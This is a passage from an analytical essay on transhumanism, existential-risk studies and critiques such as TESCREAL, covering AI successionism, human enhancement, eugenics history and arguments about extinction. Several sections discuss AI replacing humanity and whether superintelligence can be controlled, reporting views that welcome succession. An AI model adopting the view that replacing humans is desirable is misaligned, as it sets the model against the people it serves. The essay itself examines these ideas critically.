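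But the same technology would let people rewrite their own minds, including their capacity for boredom. If a person makes a thousand small changes, approving each one in advance, the result may share nothing with the original except an unbroken history. In *Letter from Utopia* the posthuman only hopes that he was once the reader. People would disagree about whether the reader had survived or had died slowly and happily. The issue is older than transhumanism. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres notes that on the standard Christian account the resurrected are still fundamentally human, despite their new glorified bodies and eternal life. A transhumanist can say much the same about uploads, but a Christian can appeal to a soul that preserves the person's identity through the change.

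### The people who welcome AI successors

Some people would welcome AI successors even without any human continuity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic statement of this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent robots to work for us at first and then go their own way, as grown children do, while their human parents "silently fade away". He thought we need not lose much, because the robots would carry on our culture. He also suggested that individuals could join the robots by having a robot surgeon replace their brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient would stay conscious and check that nothing felt different.

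Later advocates of machine successors have given less thought to whether humans could join them. According to the physicist Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017), Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at a party that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for worrying about humans. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), argued that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method in which machines learn by trial and error, said in a 2023 talk that succession to AI was inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it.

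Faggella wants humanity to define and create a "worthy successor", his term for a posthuman intelligence good enough that we should gladly hand it the future. Most of the machines people might build would fail that standard, and he has devoted a series of The Trajectory to how governments could control the development of AGI.

Jacobin (2025) introduced an interview with Torres by claiming that many tech leaders, from Peter Thiel to Musk, imagine digital posthumans replacing us and see this as progress. If Tegmark's story is right, Musk took the human side, so the description fits Page and Sutton better than him. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in a 2025 interview whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated for some time, then said yes.

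Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept part of the case for successors. Both think a digital mind could matter as much as a human one, so neither can reject an AI just because it is made of silicon. They disagree with Sutton about what would succeed us. Evolution has no tendency to preserve what we value, and an AI that wins a competition for resources may be good at nothing else. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not be a reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death does not make murder acceptable. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should not go extinct and "be replaced by something bleak", which does not rule out a replacement that isn't bleak.

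Shiller's argument is harder for Bostrom and Yudkowsky to answer, because he stipulates that the successors have better lives. Bostrom could reply with a point he made in 2003, that it is plainly wrong to kill six billion people and replace them with six billion similar ones. Replacements with better lives would not obviously change that, since the wrong was done to the people who died. Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella suggests that he would side with Shiller if there were no other way, but he thinks there is one, in which people live to see the successors and can join them.

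Jan Kulveit, the former researcher at Bostrom's institute who ran its pandemic forecasts, opposes the whole outlook. In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), he argued that thinking about AI risk is painful, and that people will be drawn to beliefs that relieve the pain by making humanity's replacement seem noble or inevitable. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't refute it. An accelerationist could as easily say that predictions of doom appeal to people who want their work to feel important.

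Robin Hanson makes a better objection to the movement. He has argued that our biological descendants would also have values we find alien, just as our values would appal our distant ancestors, so it is inconsistent to fear AI and accept ordinary cultural change. The comparison is persuasive if the change takes ten thousand years, but much less so if it takes ten, because the people who lose out are then alive and can object.

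### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

In his interview with Faggella, Yudkowsky says he now wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and people to use the time to make some humans much more intelligent. The enhanced humans could then work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or decide whether anyone should. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had considered human enhancement too slow, because AI was easier and nanotechnological war would come first. He still thinks AI is easier, so he wants to stop it to give enhancement a chance to catch up.

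Human enhancement is appealing because an enhanced person starts out with human feelings and attachments, which nobody knows how to put into a machine. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* compared making a "supergenius non-social alien" with making "many genius humans", and thought the second was much safer and had most of the benefits. So the cautious plan depends on human enhancement, which transhumanists have wanted since the 1980s and which Torres calls eugenics.

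Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Doctors fertilise several eggs, sequence the embryos and implant the one with the best genetic score. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ. The standard deviation of IQ in the population is 15 points. They assumed that simple additive effects of genes account for half the variance and that half of this appears among siblings, which gives a standard deviation of

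15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5 points

among one couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The best of a hundred lies 2.5 above it, a gain of about 19. Ten times as many embryos therefore add only seven or eight points.

Those figures apply only if scientists know all the relevant genes. Using the genetic scores available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. Neither gain would be large enough to produce people who can solve problems that defeat today's best researchers, so advocates look to stronger methods.

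| Method | How it would work | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated embryo selection | Grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, combine them, and select again | Unproven in humans; unknown side effects; the child cannot consent |
| Editing embryos | Change many genes at once | Errors in editing; genes affect several traits |
| Editing adult brains | Deliver gene editors to living neurons | Hard to reach enough cells; the brain has already developed |
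| Brain-computer interfaces | Link the brain to computers or to other brains | Nobody can yet read or write thoughts well enough |
| Uploading | Scan a brain and run it faster | Partial results might help people build AI first |

The methods that could work best are slow, because a child conceived today needs at least twenty years to become a researcher. At about 62 million deaths a year, more than 1.5 billion people would die in the 25 years before the enhanced generation had done much, which is the loss of life that More and Goertzel object to.

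Brain-computer interfaces would help adults, so they attract people who think less time remains. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post, roughly estimated that humans would lose control to AI in six years, and called these devices one of the most neglected approaches to AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that wires in a paralysed person's head can let him type, but a healthy person already has a keyboard. To make someone cleverer, a device would have to load knowledge or skill directly into the brain. They don't claim this is impossible, but they say scientists are far from decoding the "data format" of thought.

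Besides the problem of speed, more intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner. They might also drift away from ordinary human values as their minds changed. Yudkowsky spent years arguing that intelligence does not bring goodness, so he can't assume that it will in their case. He also warned in *Growing Up Is Hard* that improving one part of the brain could drive a person mad. The best reply is that enhanced people would still have brains built on the human plan, would grow up among other humans, and would remain few enough and slow enough for others to notice if something went wrong. That is much more reassuring than anything we can say about a superintelligence, though it becomes less reassuring as the enhancement gets stronger.

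In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an advocate of these methods who writes as tsvibt (2025) asked whether amplifying human intelligence raises or lowers the risk from AGI. He believes it lowers the risk, but he asked for counterarguments and acknowledged that he might convince himself to abandon the work. The answer depends largely on whether superintelligence is banned first. If it is, smarter people will have decades to study the problem before anyone is allowed to act on the answer, but otherwise AI companies will be among the first to hire them.

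Torres would reject the plan even with a ban, because its ultimate purpose is to build a superintelligence. Torres wants the ban to be permanent and doubts that any amount of research could make such a machine controllable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Torres quotes, compares the hope of controlling one to a perpetual motion machine, because a system that keeps rewriting itself would have to stay safe through every future version. Physics forbids perpetual motion, but no known law forbids a mind from keeping its goals while it improves, so the analogy doesn't prove that control is impossible. If Yampolskiy is right, the most useful thing enhanced researchers could do is show that the problem has no solution and persuade everyone else to stop.

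## Are the two a single ideology, as some critics say?

Several critics have argued that transhumanism and the existential-risk movement are a single ideology, but they mean different things by this. Timnit Gebru and Torres claim that both descend from eugenics and share the aim of building general AI. Torres places Yudkowsky in the same ideological family as the people who run companies trying to build superintelligence, although Torres and Yudkowsky both want governments to stop those companies from building it. Mollie Gleiberman claims that transhumanists took up the language of safety to make their programme respectable. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp claim that the study of existential risk took its basic concepts from transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Each claim needs its own evidence, and Cremer and Kemp's is the best supported.

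### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics, according to *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of an event where they explained the term. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is the hope that people will merge with machines and spread intelligence through the universe. Ben Goertzel published a manifesto for it in 2010.

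Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm that AI systems do to marginalised groups, founded the research institute DAIR. She and Torres made their full case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, seeking to explain why so many companies had adopted AGI as a goal. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind much of this goal are rooted in eugenics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies have in common. They share a history and some members. They promise a paradise and warn of an apocalypse, as some religions do. Their leading figures have expressed discriminatory attitudes and put great weight on IQ. The ideologies also have enormous influence, thanks to billionaires such as Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Andreessen.

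There is good evidence that the two movements share members. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all moved from the extropians' mailing list into the existential-risk movement, and Bostrom's calculations about future lives helped to inspire longtermism. The funders are weaker evidence of a single ideology. Tallinn and Andreessen are both rich and interested in AI, but they have funded different things. Tallinn has paid for institutes that study how AI might kill everyone, while Andreessen regards existential risk as part of a campaign to demoralise people about technology.

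The claim of a shared aim has a bigger problem, because people in the bundle oppose each other on whether anyone should build superintelligence at all:

| Person | Connection with the bundle | Position on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Early singularitarian; the rationalist community formed around his writings | Ban it by international treaty |
| Marc Andreessen | Has called himself a "TESCREAList" | Build AI without slowing down |
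| Ben Goertzel | Transhumanist and cosmist | Build it soon, in many independent groups |
| Max More | Founder of extropianism | Don't stop its development |
| Nick Bostrom | Transhumanist whose work inspired longtermists | Build it, perhaps with a pause near the end |
| Émile Torres | Former longtermist, now a critic | Ban it permanently |

You therefore can't infer much about what someone wants done from their membership in the bundle. Yudkowsky, for example, is closer to Torres than to Andreessen on that question.

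Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins, and that nobody can understand their quarrel without knowing about them. Ozy Brennan partly agrees. In the *Asterisk* article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to a Democrat and a Republican. A medieval peasant listening to the two politicians would notice that they agree on a lot, including elections, free speech and equality before the law. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars.

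This is a large concession, since most people would find at least one of those assumptions surprising. But it leaves out how the groups differ, as the comparison also shows. "Liberal democracy" is a fair name for what Democrats and Republicans share, but no one could tell from it what either party wants to do about taxes. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say not everyone working towards AGI subscribes to these views, but argue that the ideologies drive the race to build it anyway. That is a claim about influence, and testing it would mean asking whether companies would be racing without these ideas, given how much money they expect to make from AI.

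Brennan makes a weaker point about the dispute between Torres and the longtermists. Brennan thinks they disagree about facts, such as whether AI might cause human extinction within thirty years, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Yudkowsky said much the same about his disagreement with More. In both cases, the claim holds only if the danger is high.

In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued from the left that the acronym's inventors had linked scattered ideas the way a conspiracy theorist does. They also defended a left-wing futurism based on the hope of using technology against disease, drudgery and inequality. In their view, critics who treat this hope as belonging only to Silicon Valley billionaires give up something the left should keep. The word "conspiracy" is unfair to the *First Monday* paper,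 because people can share ideas and donors without plotting. But Hughes's democratic transhumanism supports the rest of their reply, because it shows that neither transhumanism nor the wish to live much longer commits anyone to Andreessen's politics.

Transhumanists also disagree about what transhumanism is. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls it a "distinctly schismatic discourse" with a growing number of sub-categories, and says More has tried in vain to hold it to his own version. R. U. Sirius, who edited the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*, interviewed Torres for Mindplex and suspected that many of Mindplex's transhumanist readers would find Bostrom's projections of trillions of digital lives fantastical (Sirius, in *TESCREALism*).

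One part of Gebru and Torres's case does not depend on this history. According to Jaiswal, they argue that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system without a defined purpose, because nobody can say what it should and shouldn't do. An engineer can test whether a heart monitor does its job, but has no such standard for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build AI for well-defined tasks instead. Their argument also gives Yudkowsky's supporters another reason to oppose the race.

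### Three things called eugenics

People use the word "eugenics" for at least three things, and someone can support one while rejecting the others. One is coercion by governments. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered disabled people. Another is parents' use of genetic tests to choose among their embryos, which some bioethicists call liberal eugenics. A third is the claim that races or classes differ in inherited ability, which eugenicists used to justify much of the coercion.

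According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, whose followers wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other technologies seemed likely to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL bundle as the prime example of the second wave, and they doubt that it has abandoned the first wave's discriminatory attitudes.

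Transhumanism does have roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In his 2005 history, Bostrom counted both Huxley and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane among the forerunners of transhumanism. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, shows that eugenics was also tied to worry about the end of civilisation. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a future in which growing babies outside the womb had saved civilisation from the high birth rate of its "less desirable" members. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern genetics, asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying. In 1936 Huxley warned that without eugenics humanity would "gradually destroy itself". Harper, who was reviewing Thomas Moynihan's history *X-Risk*, complains that the word "eugenics" never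 appears in its 424 pages.

Harper notes that eugenicists disagreed among themselves, and that both Haldane and Huxley opposed important parts of what people now associate with eugenics. Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazis and racial eugenics. Harper also calls it "a stretch" to say, as Torres had, that Bostrom's philosophy contains everything needed for a genocidal catastrophe. He still wants existential-risk scholars to confront this past, because people with noble aims and confidence in their own judgement have done terrible harm before.

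The beliefs of earlier thinkers matter most here if someone still holds them. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) is a useful test case because it has a short entry on "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity can no longer run an advanced society. Haldane had the same worry eighty years earlier. Bostrom raised it mainly to set it aside. He pointed out that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. He also expected genetic engineering to let parents choose more intelligent children. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, treats the entry as a revival of interwar eugenics. The idea did come from there, but while Bostrom kept the interest in intelligence, he replaced control over who has children with choice by parents.

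The 2003 version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which sets out the transhumanists' official position, condemned the forced sterilisation of the early twentieth century, rejected the racial and class assumptions behind it, and defended parents' right to decide for themselves. Torres replies that intentions may not matter much. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be almost "indistinguishable from what the eugenicists of old hoped to bring about", with more uniform societies, less liberty and greater inequality.

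Free choices can produce this kind of result without government coercion, for example if rich parents buy advantages for their children and everyone picks the same traits. But the danger comes from inequality and social pressure, and a government could reduce it by paying for everyone's access and protecting people who refuse. The danger is not evidence that longtermists share Galton's goals. Most of their practical work, such as monitoring dangerous viruses or testing AI systems, does not involve changing anyone's genes.

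### Bostrom's email

The strongest evidence of racism is a message Bostrom sent to the extropians' list in 1996, as a 23-year-old student. In a discussion of blunt ways of speaking, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he liked this wording and thought the claim was true. He said he did not dislike black people or want anyone to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark.

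In his January 2023 apology, Bostrom completely repudiated the email, calling it disgusting and the slur repulsive. He wrote that it did not accurately represent his views, then or now, and that unequal access to education, food and health care is deeply unfair. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups and would leave the question to others. He said he did not support eugenics in the common sense of the word, but noted that bioethicists also use it for practices such as letting parents who use IVF have their embryos screened.

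Many readers thought this inadequate. Grba, citing Torres, writes that Bostrom failed to withdraw his central claim about race and intelligence and partly defended eugenics. Whether the second complaint is fair depends on what is meant by eugenics, since embryo screening is legal and common in many countries. The first complaint is fairer, because Bostrom disowned the whole email but could have said plainly whether he still held the belief about race he had stated in it. It is also hard to see how the email misrepresented his views in 1996, since he wrote in it that he thought the claim was true.

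Research on enhancement does not support the claim. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the gains from embryo selection concerns genetic differences among one couple's embryos. Such differences can be large even if the gap between two groups comes entirely from how people live. Plants grown from one packet of seeds vary in height for genetic reasons, but if someone plants half the seeds in poor soil, the soil explains why those plants are shorter on average.

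In January 2023, Oxford University condemned the views in Bostrom's email "in the strongest terms possible", but after an investigation it accepted his apology as sincere. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the main organisations in the effective altruism movement, also condemned his words within days, while members of the movement argued on its forum about whether he deserved a defence.

The email shows what one founder wrote as a young man and expected to be able to say on the extropians' list. His later arguments about existential risk do not depend on it. A total utilitarian gives everyone's well-being the same weight, whatever their race or intelligence. Finding out whether racist beliefs are unusually common in the movement would require some comparison with other groups, not just a collection of offensive remarks by prominent members.

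Some scholars now take the eugenic lineage as a starting point. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites Gebru and Torres for it and argues that it helps explain why AI safety researchers neglect racism. Working with Serena Oduro, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named black communities.

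The classification explains part of these numbers. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics, and misuse and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics even if its authors thought of it as safety research. The definitions don't explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing, so the neglect is probably real. But it need not come from eugenics, since people who think a machine may soon kill everyone would concentrate on that danger even if their field had no connection to eugenics.

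### Was safety a disguise?

Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, the extropians' libertarianism and extreme optimism had become a liability by the late 1990s, so Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce and others presented the same technologies as a humanitarian cause. Some promised that the technologies would save lives, while others warned that they could end the world and asked for money to develop them safely. She thinks the warnings worked better, because admitting the dangers first protected transhumanists against criticism, which she calls inoculation, and made the technologies seem inevitable. In her view, the public was then left to choose between safe and unsafe superintelligence, and the option of having none was no longer discussed.

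Her main evidence for a deliberate strategy is a 2002 paper by Hughes. As Gleiberman quotes it, he urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the technologies "safe, effective, and equitably distributed". He said this would help them answer their critics and win public support.

This shows that Hughes thought about public relations, but it does little to explain the concern with existential risk. "Safe and effective" is what regulators ask of a medicine, and the fear that an implant might harm its user is very different from the fear that a machine might kill everyone. Hughes was also a social democrat who believed what he was recommending. The dates don't fit a public-relations explanation either, since Bostrom was already urging transhumanists to take risk more seriously, and arguing with Yudkowsky about superintelligence,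 in 1998. They were writing to fellow transhumanists, most of whom were more worried about delay than danger and did not need reassurance. If the concern had been a front for outsiders, it should have appeared first in public, but it appeared first on the mailing list.

Gleiberman has better evidence that the transhumanists' methods of persuasion anticipated effective altruism. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked potential supporters, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It said that superintelligence would solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, so helping to create it was the best use of their money. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that a donor would add more years of healthy life by funding research on ageing than by feeding the starving. Both appeals came before Ord and MacAskill met in 2009. Ord had already worked with Bostrom by then. In "The Reversal Test",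 published in 2006, they argued that anyone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence should explain why the present level is the best one. People who cannot explain it may be biased towards the status quo.

So at least one founder of effective altruism knew transhumanist arguments well and had defended enhancement himself. This does not establish Gleiberman's claim that the campaign against global poverty was a stepping stone to transhumanist aims. Ord seems to have cared about both, and he would hardly have needed to give away a tenth of his own income if the campaign were only a front.

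Gleiberman also looks at funding. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, more than $8 million for research on ageing, and about $3 million to an MIT group that maps brains, work she describes as a first step towards digital minds. She argues that much so-called safety work develops the technologies it is supposed to make safe. For example, effective altruists praised and funded OpenAI as a careful organisation, and it then started an industry-wide race with ChatGPT.

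The example is damaging, and Yudkowsky might well agree with it. But it shows that the funders misjudged the effect of their grant, and Gleiberman allows that the harm may have been inadvertent. The other grants are weak evidence of a hidden programme, because the same foundation has paid for many things unrelated to transhumanism, including malaria nets. Brennan describes its approach as a portfolio, in which a donor supports many causes because the best opportunities in any one run out.

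The idea of inoculation is hard to disprove. If enthusiasm for AI and warnings about it both promote AI, then nothing a transhumanist says about AI can be evidence of sincere fear. Actions are better evidence. Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build a superintelligence and now wants governments to prevent anyone from building one, by force if necessary, which suggests that he isn't trying to promote the technology.

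He and his colleagues still hope for superintelligence eventually. Gleiberman quotes Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable, on an astronomical scale, to being wiped out by it. In 2015 Bostrom told the *Washington Post* that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". These quotations support her claim that the old goals survived, but they weaken the claim of a disguise, since Bostrom stated his view openly to a newspaper.

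She is right that the vocabulary changed, probably in part because Bostrom's institute was under early pressure to look respectable. Changing words to suit an audience is much more common, and much easier to prove, than a plan to promote an ideology covertly.

### What the founding papers assume

In *Democratising Risk* (2024, revised from a 2021 version), Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk began with a "techno-utopian approach" that still dominates it. This approach combines three views: transhumanism, which holds that posthuman lives could be much better than ours; total utilitarianism, which holds that the more such lives there are, the better; and strong longtermism, which holds that protecting this future can matter more than helping people now. On this approach, a disaster is anything that permanently prevents people from realising the future's potential value.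 Cremer and Kemp make no claim about eugenics or hidden motives.

Cremer and Kemp drew their evidence mostly from texts. They counted 1,046 citations to Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, which provide the standard definitions of existential risk. They found much of the same outlook in the field's popular books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They also found a few other frameworks, but these had attracted far less attention and offered no alternative definition of existential risk.

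Critics argue that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is not neutral, because it includes a fair and sustainable world without major technological progress as well as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Bostrom never said that the two are equally bad, but someone who strictly followed his maxipok rule would treat them alike.

Cremer and Kemp weaken their own case by mistakenly writing that the original definition of existential risk concerned a failure to reach technological maturity. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of posthumanity instead, which is even better evidence that the field began from a transhumanist idea of what humanity has to lose.

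Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these beliefs. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs, so total utilitarians must be fewer. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular belief may be true, but they worry that a small and unusual group may persuade governments to take dangerous measures on everyone's behalf. They want scholars to study how disasters happen separately from what would make humanity's future good, and they want a wider public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

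Scholars cannot study catastrophes without making some value judgments, since calling something a catastrophe implies that it is bad. But almost everyone agrees that a billion deaths would be bad, while far fewer agree that it would be bad if humanity stayed human forever. The 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* had already shown that specialists can study disasters that kill many people without settling whether staying human would also be a disaster.

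That collection also shows that the charge has limits, because part of the field has long worked without the techno-utopian definition. An author may also cite Bostrom's paper just as a reference for the term, without accepting its assumptions. Cremer and Kemp call their approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual thinkers fit to different degrees, much as economists speak of capitalism although no two capitalist countries are the same. This is reasonable, but it makes the charge hard to disprove, because anyone who rejects one of the three beliefs can be counted as a variation. A better test would be to ask researchers what they believe, or to check whether their recommendations change when they drop one of the beliefs.

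The three beliefs are also less coherent and mutually reinforcing than Cremer and Kemp claim, although their description fits *Astronomical Waste*. A transhumanist who mainly wants living people to escape ageing has much more reason to hurry technological development than a total utilitarian does. Someone can hold all three beliefs, but the conflict between them is one of the main reasons transhumanists and the existential-risk movement quarrel.

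Grba uses Cremer and Kemp's three parts to structure his account of existential-risk studies, and says that the field is not monolithic. He connects the field with business more closely than they do. In his view, talk of superintelligence gives technology companies undeserved authority and distracts from the harm their products already do. Companies may well benefit in this way, but they would benefit even if the warnings were true.

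The evidence best supports Cremer and Kemp's version because it requires only that the founding papers used transhumanist ideas to define what humanity could lose, which anyone can check by reading them. It does not require a secret plan or agreement about whether to build AI. This version describes Bostrom's side of the movement better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's hopes for the future are as transhumanist as Bostrom's, but his argument that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone depends on claims about machines and their goals. That argument would give people now alive a reason to worry even if nobody came after them.

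## Can one work to reduce existential risk without being a transhumanist?

The general case for reducing existential risk is that humanity could die out, that this would be very bad, and that people can make it less likely. None of these premises is about posthumans. Transhumanism becomes relevant through the standard definition of existential risk, under which some futures are disasters even though nobody dies in them. The available surveys aren't enough to determine how many of the people who work on these risks are transhumanists.

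### Could humanity die out?

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) set out the case for a general audience and argued that nature is not the main threat. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the species in each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly much lower. This inference is weakened because only a species that survived can look back at its record. But mammal species typically last around a million years, which also suggests that the natural risk in any one century is small.

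People have created the larger dangers. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reprints Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 from all natural causes, one in 1,000 from nuclear war, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with ours, and one in six overall. These are personal judgements, and many people think they are far too high. But even a hundredth of his figure for either AI or engineered pandemics would be higher than his figure for natural causes.

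People have already reduced some of these risks, which supports the third premise. Astronomers have found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The premise is less certain for AI, because researchers disagree about which work helps, and a funder who backs the wrong project may increase the risk.

### Why would extinction be bad?

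Someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to prevent extinction, which would kill all of them. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no appeal to the far future, would justify governments spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks than they do now.

Suppose $400 billion would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. In expectation, that would save 340,000 Americans. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the benefit to Americans alone would be $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost. The same spending would save about 8.2 million people worldwide, at nearly $50,000 each. The best charities in poor countries save a life for about a tenth of that, so a donor who counts only living people should probably pay for malaria prevention first.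 Both results depend on the assumed cut in risk, which nobody can measure.

Concern for living people also gives extinction no special status. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation could last a very long time. If only living people count, Parfit was wrong, and a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people deserves almost as much attention as extinction.

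People who agree with Parfit need a reason to care whether anyone comes after us, but they don't need to want posthumans. The most direct reason is that future people's lives matter too, even if those people are no healthier or cleverer than we are. Ord adds that we have a duty to earlier generations, who worked, and sometimes died, for a world they expected others to inherit. If we let humanity end, we fail them. One could object that nobody can harm the dead, or that we rightly ignore many of our ancestors' wishes. But even for people who feel this duty, it gives little reason to want posthumans, since most of our ancestors hoped for human descendants.

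The philosopher Samuel Scheffler found a reason to care about humanity's survival in what living people value. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine learning that they would live out their natural lives, but that everyone else would die thirty days after their own death. Many would see little point in looking for a cure for cancer, writing a novel or maintaining a tradition. Much of what people do now therefore depends on there being others to continue it, even if they will never meet them. This is a strong argument for caring about the next few centuries, but a weaker one for caring about the next billion years, because a novelist doesn't usually need readers that far ahead.

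Ord also asks people to judge humanity as they might judge a person. On this view, a species that takes large risks with its whole future for small present gains is imprudent and impatient, like a reckless adolescent.

These concerns agree about extinction but give different verdicts on a world in which healthy, contented humans live on Earth for as long as they can and never become anything else:

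| Concern | Why extinction would be bad | Is the permanently human world a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | All of them die | No, unless technology could have saved them from ageing |
| Past generations | Nobody continues what they began | No |
| Human culture | Languages, music and traditions end | No |
| Future generations | They never live | Only if there could have been many more lives, or much better ones |
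| Transhumanism | Nobody becomes posthuman | Yes |

### Which conclusions need transhumanism?

Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a lasting dystopia. One example he gives of a lasting dystopia is a world that permanently renounces technological progress, but his reason is not transhumanist. An asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually destroy people who had no means of protecting themselves.

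This makes stagnation dangerous, but much less urgent than the other risks. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 a century, natural disasters would take about a million years, on average, to end humanity. People could also keep enough technology to deflect asteroids and give up the rest. To treat permanent stagnation as a disaster comparable to extinction, someone must think it forfeits something of enormous value, such as posthuman life or a vast number of ordinary human lives in space. So this view requires either a transhumanist premise or a strong preference for large populations.

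Some other conclusions depend more directly on transhumanist ideas: the estimates that count simulated minds as people, the view that machines could replace us without great loss, and the argument for hurrying towards superintelligence to end ageing.

Ord himself shares some transhumanist views. Years before *The Precipice*, he defended enhancement with Bostrom, and in the book he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we may create. He thinks changing ourselves would be risky, but that staying exactly as we are forever might waste most of our potential. In a talk for the website Edge, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, he called present humanity a seed that could "grow into something even more amazing". But his advice for this century does not depend on these views. He wants people to make themselves safe first, then think for a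 long time before doing anything irreversible. Someone who hopes they will decide to stay human can support both steps.

### The scientists who worried first

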